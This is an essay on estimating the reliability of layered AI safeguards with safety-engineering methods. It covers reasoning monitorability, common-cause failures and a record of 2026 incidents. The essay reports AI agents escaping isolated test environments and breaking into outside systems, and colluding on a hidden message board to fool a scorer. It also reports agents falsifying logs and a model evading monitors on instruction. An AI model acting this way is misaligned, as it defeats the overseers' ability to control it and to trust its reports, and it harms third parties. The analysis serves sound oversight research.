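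These tests are useful, but OpenAI has not given the numbers an engineer would need, such as how many cases it replayed and what share the monitor caught. The tests also start from incidents somebody had already noticed. Any staged task can reveal a broken log feed, but a blind spot in the monitor's judgement can show up only if someone thinks to include that kind of harm.

### Chain-of-thought monitorability

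Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many developers hope monitors can detect bad intentions in those steps. Monitorability is how well a monitor can determine what a model did, and why, from the evidence available to it.

OpenAI measures monitorability with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In one type, the tester gives the model a hint and checks whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In another, the monitor must tell whether a model cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor detects by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

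A monitor can score highly and still raise an unworkable number of false alarms. One that detects 95 per cent of harmful actions and clears 99.9 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.949. If it cleared only 99 per cent, its score would fall only slightly, to 0.941, but it would raise 100,000 false alarms in ten million actions instead of 10,000. These scores help developers compare models, but they don't show whether a monitor would work at the base rates of real use.

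In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. These results are the main argument for accepting a signal that comes from the model itself.

Astra's reasoning was less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. A monitor that saw everything also did worse on Astra overall. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, partly because it more often disclosed in its final answers that it had used a hint, although OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to quirks of the tests.

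AISI's measurements suggest that one cause is the ability to solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI estimated how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve this way, measured by how long the problem would take a person. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI didn't test whether Astra could get past monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

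OpenAI also measures how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model that can't control its reasoning would presumably struggle to disguise it. When OpenAI introduced this test earlier in 2026, it took models' poor results as support for relying on monitoring. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent, so the test no longer provides that support for Astra.

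When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, even against parts of the monitoring system the company uses. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write down to complete a difficult task. Reasoning monitors may therefore deserve more credit for hazards that require long planning than for those a model can cause with little thought.

#### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

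OpenAI tries to protect the signal by hiding a model's chain of thought from the systems that grade the model during training. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, training might stop the cheating, or it might only stop the model from writing about it. The MIRI essay describes the second outcome as turning evident failures into hidden ones. A factory would run a similar risk if it paid operators according to a gauge's reading and let them adjust the gauge.

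The policy needs checking like any other safeguard. According to *AI News*, a post on the community site Skool, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally included the chain of thought in the reward process during some training runs, affecting several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI reported no clear signs that the models had become harder to monitor, fixed the fault, and asked three outside organisations to review its analysis.

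Following the policy may not be enough either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating why.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said monitorability has "no good substitute now", according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, calls preserving monitorability a core goal, and the company is looking into alternatives, such as reading the model's internal activity. OpenAI also says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't give the limit. A process engineer would set a minimum detection rate for each hazard before building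 the next model, and would stop counting the monitor as a protection layer if detection on the new model fell below that rate.

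## Do several imperfect layers make one reliable system?

AI developers usually combine alignment training, classifiers and monitoring, hoping that each will stop what the others miss. Engineers call this defence in depth, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

Dung and Mai use arithmetic to show why layering imperfect safeguards is attractive. They compare one safeguard that fails one time in 100 with ten weaker safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only one time in ten billion (0.1¹⁰).

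If the ten safeguards always fail on the same occasions, however, the combination fails one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Even a little dependence removes most of the gain. Suppose one prohibited request in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all ten. The combination then fails at least once in 1,000 requests, which is ten million times the rate in the first calculation.

### What a shared cause costs

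Engineers often describe partial dependence with a beta factor (β), the share of a layer's failures whose cause also defeats the other layers. For two layers that each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of p:

combined PFD ≈ ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

The squared term is the chance that the layers fail separately on the same demand, and β × p is the chance that a shared cause defeats both. If each layer has a PFD of 0.01, the result depends heavily on β:

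| Share of failures with a common cause | Combined PFD | Safety integrity level (SIL) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | SIL 3 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | SIL 2 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | SIL 2 |
| All | 0.01 | SIL 1 |

If a tenth of failures share a cause, the pair fails about 11 times as often as two independent layers would. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would barely help, lowering the combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Keeping two layers but halving the share of failures with a common cause (β) would lower it to about 0.0006.

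The combined PFD is also the chance that one layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the other fails when the first has failed. In the 10 per cent case, that second figure is about 11 per cent, although the layer fails on only 1 per cent of all demands. Testing two AI safeguards separately would not reveal this figure, but a developer could estimate it by collecting the attacks that got past one and trying them on the other.

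### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers argued about independence in the 1980s because of N-version programming. In this method, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. Supporters expected the versions to fail independently because they were written separately.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and checked the results against those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

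The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs. Collusion between classmates probably doesn't explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

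Knight and Leveson suggested, as one of several possible explanations, that different programmers make the same mistakes in some parts of the problem because those parts are harder. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but not equivalent at the computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked a case when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these errors.

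Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students blamed a casual programming process, too little testing and a small problem. They cited a UCLA experiment in which programmers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. The reply comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but it has good outside support. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

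Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on an average of 700 in every million inputs, and a group of three failed on 40, about 17 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on only about one in a million. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, regard the benefit of voting as considerable, but warn that when two channels each fail on one demand in a thousand, engineers can't claim that the pair will fail on only one in a million.

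The method is attracting interest again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. If a single model writes all the versions, there is reason to expect them to share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

#### Hard demands

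Two layers can fail together even if their designs have nothing in common. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe one reason, which is that some demands are harder than others. When one channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

Suppose 2 per cent of demands are hard, each layer fails on half of them, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each layer then has a PFD of 0.01. Even if chance alone decides which hard demands each layer misses, both will miss a quarter of them:

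0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

This is 50 times the product of the two PFDs, 0.0001. For AI safeguards, the hard demands include requests from skilled attackers, who look for ones that are hard to stop. Dependence between safeguards is therefore likely to be worse under attack than in ordinary use.

### Why tests can't confirm independence

Knight and Leveson could reject the hypothesis that their programs failed independently because there were enough failures to count. Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could confirm independence for very reliable programs.

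In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, any two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose a shared weakness makes this happen once in ten million hours instead. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then assume independence and estimate that a three-version system would fail three times in ten billion hours, which is over 300 times too optimistic.

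Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly. That takes as long as testing a single system to the same standard, so redundancy does not avoid the testing problem.

When their targets are less extreme, AI developers can test all their safeguards together, without assuming anything about how the layers interact. By the formula for failure-free tests, 30,000 refusals in a row would support a combined PFD below 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence. The test requests would still have to match real use.

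### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai asked which conditions would defeat several alignment techniques at once. Besides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its variant with AI feedback, they considered five techniques:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
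- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the combined result.

The table gives their judgement of whether each condition threatens each technique.

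| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability becomes extreme or rises suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
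| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow retraining causes broad misconduct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table's entries for AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are identical. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because people supply all its feedback. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three techniques, so combining them would add little protection. Dung and Mai attribute much of this overlap to the shared approach of training a model on a large body of data and then adjusting its behaviour.

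Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but they know of no highly capable general system trained by debate, and the two methods may not work together. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses in the table, but it would probably be much less capable than its competitors, so developers would have little incentive to build it.

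Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the existing ones. Suppose the existing safeguards fail on 10 per cent of demands. Adding a layer that fails on 5 per cent of demands, but only when the existing safeguards also fail, would give a combined PFD of 0.05. Adding a layer that fails on 20 per cent of demands, independently of the others, would give 0.02.

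The matrix can't supply a beta factor. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible, so two techniques could share a weakness that causes failure once in ten cases or once in a million. Dung and Mai reached their verdicts by argument, not experiment, and call the analysis highly exploratory. In three places, they are more pessimistic in the text than in the table. They write that deception and collusion could affect iterated amplification, and that extreme capability would threaten Scientist AI. They also left out monitoring and other protections that work after training, so the matrix doesn't show whether a classifier would fail in the same conditions as RLHF.

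Most of these conditions also apply to a whole model rather than to a single request. If a model has learned to pretend that it is aligned, every technique vulnerable to this pretense may be compromised on every request, and adding more such techniques would do little to reduce the risk.

### Probes and classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measured some of the overlap between two kinds of safeguard. They compared a probe on the main model's internal signals with external classifiers that read the text, using about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain prohibited information.

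Scores from the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, and it needed less computation. A second safeguard therefore seems to add more when it uses a different kind of evidence from the first.

The result falls well short of showing that the two safeguards fail independently. Correlation between scores doesn't measure how often both safeguards miss the same attack. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair using the same data on which they compared the pairs, which may make the combinations look better than they are. The testers did not design these attacks to defeat the probe and the classifier together, as a determined attacker would. The two safeguards may also share causes of failure, since the researchers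 trained both on the same kind of synthetic data and built the classifier from another Claude model.

How a developer connects two safeguards matters as much as how different they are. If either can block an exchange, an attack has to get past both. In Anthropic's production system, the probe sends only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the external classifier, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If, hypothetically, each safeguard independently missed 2 per cent of attacks, the pair would miss 0.04 per cent if either could block an attack, but about 4 per cent if both had to flag it.

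Anthropic reduces this problem by having the probe send the classifier far more exchanges than the system finally blocks. Even so, an engineer would count the probe and classifier as one layer with one probability of failure on demand (PFD).

### One complex channel and one simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a type of system in which engineers can justify multiplying two probabilities. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The hard-wired backup channel does much less and is much simpler, so it might have no design faults. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never have a critical failure however long it runs.

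Suppose the complex channel fails on a demand with probability A, and there is a probability B that the simple channel has some fault. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair can't fail. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex channel does. This gives:

combined PFD ≤ A × B

Multiplication works here because B describes the whole design rather than how it behaves on one demand. A hard demand makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it can't introduce a fault into a perfect channel.

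Both channels could still fail because the engineers misunderstood what the plant needed, or because of a fault in something they share. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes:

combined PFD ≤ C + (1 − C) × A × B

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter explaining the method, gives an example where A and B are both one in 1,000 and C, the term for common causes, is one in 100,000. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, and common causes account for over 90 per cent of it. Making the complex channel ten times more reliable would lower the total only to about 1.01 in 100,000.

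The method requires a safe state that the system can always reach. Unless either channel can trigger that state by itself, something must also reliably recognise when the complex channel has failed. Engineers need strong evidence for the simple channel, such as a mathematical proof that its program meets a correct specification. If they find even one critical fault in it, the claim of perfection no longer holds and they have to replace the channel. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

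### What could be the simple channel for AI?

The simple channel would have to work without judging what a text means or what a model intends, since that takes another complex model. The best candidates are limits on what an agent can access. Astra's alignment training failed to stop it from using a service's secret token to read Slack messages, but it couldn't have used the token if its environment hadn't contained it. A database can reject every delete command sent from an agent's account, and a computer with no network connection can't attack other computers.

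Suppose we credit alignment training with only a tenfold reduction in risk, so A is 0.1. Suppose also that the chance of a flaw in a permission limit is 1 in 100, and the chance that a common cause defeats both layers is 1 in 1,000. The combined PFD would be at most about 0.002, which is in SIL 2, although the training alone would fall just short of SIL 1. These figures are invented, and the developer would have to justify the 1 in 100 chance of a flaw.

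The justification could be difficult because even a one-line permission rule depends on an operating system, an identity system and the people who configure them. The isolation failures of 2026 show that real barriers can have gaps. An agent that is good at hacking may search for those gaps, which makes Littlewood and Rushby's worst case, in which an imperfect channel always fails when needed, fairly realistic. For a large sandbox that probably has some exploitable flaw, B is close to 1 and the formula gives it almost no credit.

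Simple limits also cover some hazards much better than others:

| Hazard | Possible simple channel | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's records | Read-only access | Leaking or misreporting the records |
| An agent attacks outside computers | No network connection | Attacks during tasks that need the internet |
| An agent makes unauthorised payments | A spending limit enforced by the bank | Payments below the limit |
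| An agent plants a flaw in code it is allowed to edit | None that leaves it able to edit freely | The flaw itself |
| A chatbot explains how to make a weapon | Blocking an entire subject | Requests that disguise the subject |

In the last two cases, the harmful action uses the same access as the useful work. A rule blocking all virology would be simple only if something else could reliably recognise virology, and it would also block vaccine research. Taking the model offline would prevent the harm, but also all the useful work.

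For these hazards, developers have to rely on several complex layers. They can make the layers as different as possible and let each one block by itself. But they can't justify multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate how often the whole system fails, so the evidence has to come from testing attacks against all the layers together.

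## What does the record of incidents show?

Engineers learn how well protections work from testing and from operating experience, the record of what happened in real use. To estimate a failure rate from that record, they need the number of dangerous failures and the exposure, meaning the hours of running or the number of demands. If a company has run 40 shut-off valves for ten years and two have stuck, the exposure is 400 valve-years and the estimated rate is one failure per 200 valve-years. With only two failures the estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from one per 1,650 valve-years to one per 55.

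### Proven in use

A supplier may argue that a product is "proven in use", meaning that its service record can substitute for evidence about how it was built. Assessors had told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers want to derive a safety integrity level (SIL) directly from the hours in their logs. Ladkin and Littlewood say this generally won't work, because service records have to meet the same conditions as tests.

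For example, the supplier needs to have noticed every failure. If the valves' owner notices a stuck valve only when a tank overflows, there may have been more than two failures.

A good record can also hide a dependency. In one case Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that its software did not rely on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of service in places with a good signal would not have revealed the dependency.

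### Precursors

Serious accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much from them, so engineers also study precursors, which are events that could have become accidents if something else had failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an accident sequence precursor programme since 1979. Its analysts enter each event into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given the protections that still worked. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

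Analysts can use these results to estimate risk without waiting for an accident. If 500 reactor-years produced ten precursors, each with a one in 10,000 chance of core damage, the rough accident frequency would be 10 × 0.0001 ÷ 500, or two per million reactor-years. US law requires operators to report such events, so the count does not depend on what they choose to disclose.

A precursor can help prevent an accident only if the right people hear about it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was at low power, suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor urged their employer to warn other plants, but the company did not do so in time. Eighteen months later,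 much the same sequence of events at Three Mile Island melted about half the reactor core.

### The incidents of 2026

Three incidents from 2026 have fairly clear dates:

| When | What failed | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Test networks that should have been closed were open to the internet, and Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months |
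| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Nine days from the first breach until OpenAI made the connection |
| 20 October | About 40 agents in a safety experiment searched Epoch AI's live website for confidential data | Epoch AI, a research organisation | 27 days until the incident became public |

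The July attack happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

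Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of the four incidents the company has since reviewed. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious code published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

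This account of the October case is second-hand, from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report that relays BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had told agents to obtain the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

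Other cases came out in late September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack American government sites.

#### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives the dates of several earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or its significance |
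| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brought down a shared internal service, and responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The first warning came about 46 days before the breach of Hugging Face, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

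A precursor analyst would have asked in May how likely the next escape was to harm an outside company. If each escape had a 5 per cent chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such breach in ten escapes would be about 40 per cent. A real estimate would need a model of the remaining protections, like the risk model of a reactor. But even a rough estimate would have given the on-call staff in June a reason to stop the test.

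### Common causes

In all three incidents, agents turned to real systems after getting stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. In five of Anthropic's six runs, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target before it attacked a real one. Trajectory Labs made its task impossible on purpose.

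This looks like a systematic failure triggered by impossible tasks. Developers could make it less common by removing such tasks, or by rewarding an agent for reporting that it can't finish. They are unlikely to find every impossible task in advance, so they would still need the network to contain the agent.

Both developers relied on isolation that did not exist. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, knew that a misconfiguration had left Claude's internet connection open. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. That check would have been a simple proof test of the isolation, because the route was already open. OpenAI's problem was harder to detect. OpenAI had blocked direct access, but its agents used previously unknown weaknesses in a shared service that could reach the internet, so an ordinary connection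 test would probably have passed.

All three of Anthropic's breaches involved Irregular's environment and the same misunderstanding about internet access, so an investigator would attribute them to a common cause and then check who else used the same set-up. If a contractor supplies several developers, one wrong setting can affect all of them, even if each has good controls of its own.

The companies were slow to detect the incidents, even though the evidence was available. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three of its incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It had recorded what its models did, but nobody had read the records closely enough. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, although OpenAI now knows what to look for.

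### Why there is no failure rate

Anthropic comes closest to publishing an exposure figure. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found a breach in six, or about one in 23,500. If this rate were a probability of failure on demand (PFD), it would fall in SIL 4. But a demand arises only when the model can reach a real system and has some reason to attack it. If 600 of the runs met both conditions, the PFD would be 1 per cent. In AISI's tests with open internet access, about 8 per cent of runs had incidents.

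Even counting the failures is difficult. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Because the attacking agents shared instructions and discoveries, the attack could count as one failure or as 700.

The larger totals are even less useful. Mills's unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, and that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Depending on the exact numbers, dividing incidents by test runs could give 1 per cent or 45 per cent. The incidents also include failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misconduct, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

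Public reports may cover only a fraction of incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in over 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that relays NBC News. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, OpenAI's published incidents leave out about two thirds of the total.

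Developers had also reduced the safeguards in many of these tests to measure what the models could do. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the attack, restoring the instructions and software used in its products could cut a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A failure rate from the original tests would therefore be a poor measure of the risk from customers' use. It would still matter to companies like Hugging Face, because developers run such tests regularly and the people at risk have not agreed to take part. Internal testing therefore needs its own reliability target and exposure figures.

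The record is more useful for disproving claims than for establishing them. One escape shows that a test environment was not isolated, but a year without a reported escape would show little unless outsiders knew how many tests the developer ran and how thoroughly it checked for escapes.

### Investigations compared with aviation

International rules for investigating air accidents come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, explains that an investigation should find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, and does not assign blame or liability. The two reports on the Hugging Face attack, both published on 26 August, differ from this model in several ways:

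| | Annex 13 | OpenAI's report | Wijk and colleagues' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | An independent state authority | The developer, with outside advisers | Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group |
| Scope | The authority decides | OpenAI decided | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Evidence | Unrestricted access | The developer's own records | Records that OpenAI supplied, with no direct access to its systems |
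| Publication | The authority decides | OpenAI decided | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Time | Within a year if possible | About five weeks after disclosure | Six days on site |

OpenAI's report is unusually detailed about dates and about the signals the company missed, but it does not explain why on-call staff let the test continue in June. An air accident investigator would want to know what the staff had seen, what their instructions were and whether they had the authority to stop the test.

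Wijk and colleagues took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. The agreed scope left out the questions that matter most for preventing another attack: how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also could not run the model behind most of the attack.

The evidence was hard to trust. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that the model might have misled them. For an AI system, the equivalent of a flight recorder would be a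 log that the agent can't alter, and investigators would need an independent way to read it.

METR has called for fuller investigations. The Decoder reports that these would try to trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address the cause, and that they could take weeks or months. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

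AI also lacks aviation's separation of learning from blame. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that people can speak more freely to investigators. OpenAI voluntarily published its account of the incident, and California sued over the same incident less than three months later. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and wants civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every major developer faces such risks.

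Other developers may decide it is safer to publish less. Legally protecting their reports would reduce that incentive, but aviation combines such protection with mandatory reporting and an investigator the airline does not choose. Without those two conditions, a developer could decide what to disclose and also be protected from the consequences.

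## What do developers and regulators require today?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how safe a model must be before they release it. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, and noted that new laws increasingly build on these documents. Regulators can therefore end up holding a company to a standard it wrote itself.

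### Capability thresholds

Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause or enable severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and before release it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Such safeguards are also required during development if a model reaches Critical capability, meaning it could create new ways of causing severe harm.

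These thresholds resemble the design assurance levels for aircraft software, which also depend on the worst that could happen. But DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at level A, while OpenAI relies more on case-by-case judgement. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

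OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, divides each main hazard except harmful manipulation into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches tier 2 when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for most hazards, but it doesn't state what probability it would accept. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

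Two of OpenAI's practices are closer to safety engineering. The company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used thresholds too. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's commitment to have internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, review a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. It also quotes Anthropic's commitment, in its policy at the time, to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development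 if it did not have adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did publish numerical limits. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model:

- It must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal test of biology and chemistry questions.
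- It must be dishonest less than one time in two on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

If these were probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs), one in 20 would fall in safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and one in two would be five times the highest PFD that any level allows.

But benchmark questions differ from the demands a model faces in use. xAI developed its test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, whereas attackers write their own questions and can rephrase the ones that fail. If each new wording had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts would have about a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one. The MASK limit is even harder to interpret. xAI used it as a sign of whether people might lose control of a model, but a lie on the test doesn't correspond to any particular accident.

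xAI also didn't explain how it had arrived at one in 20. An engineer would have started from the harm. If people sent 20 queries a year whose answers could make a mass attack possible, and society would tolerate one such answer in 1,000 years (both figures are invented), the limit would be 0.00005, which is 1,000 times stricter than xAI's.

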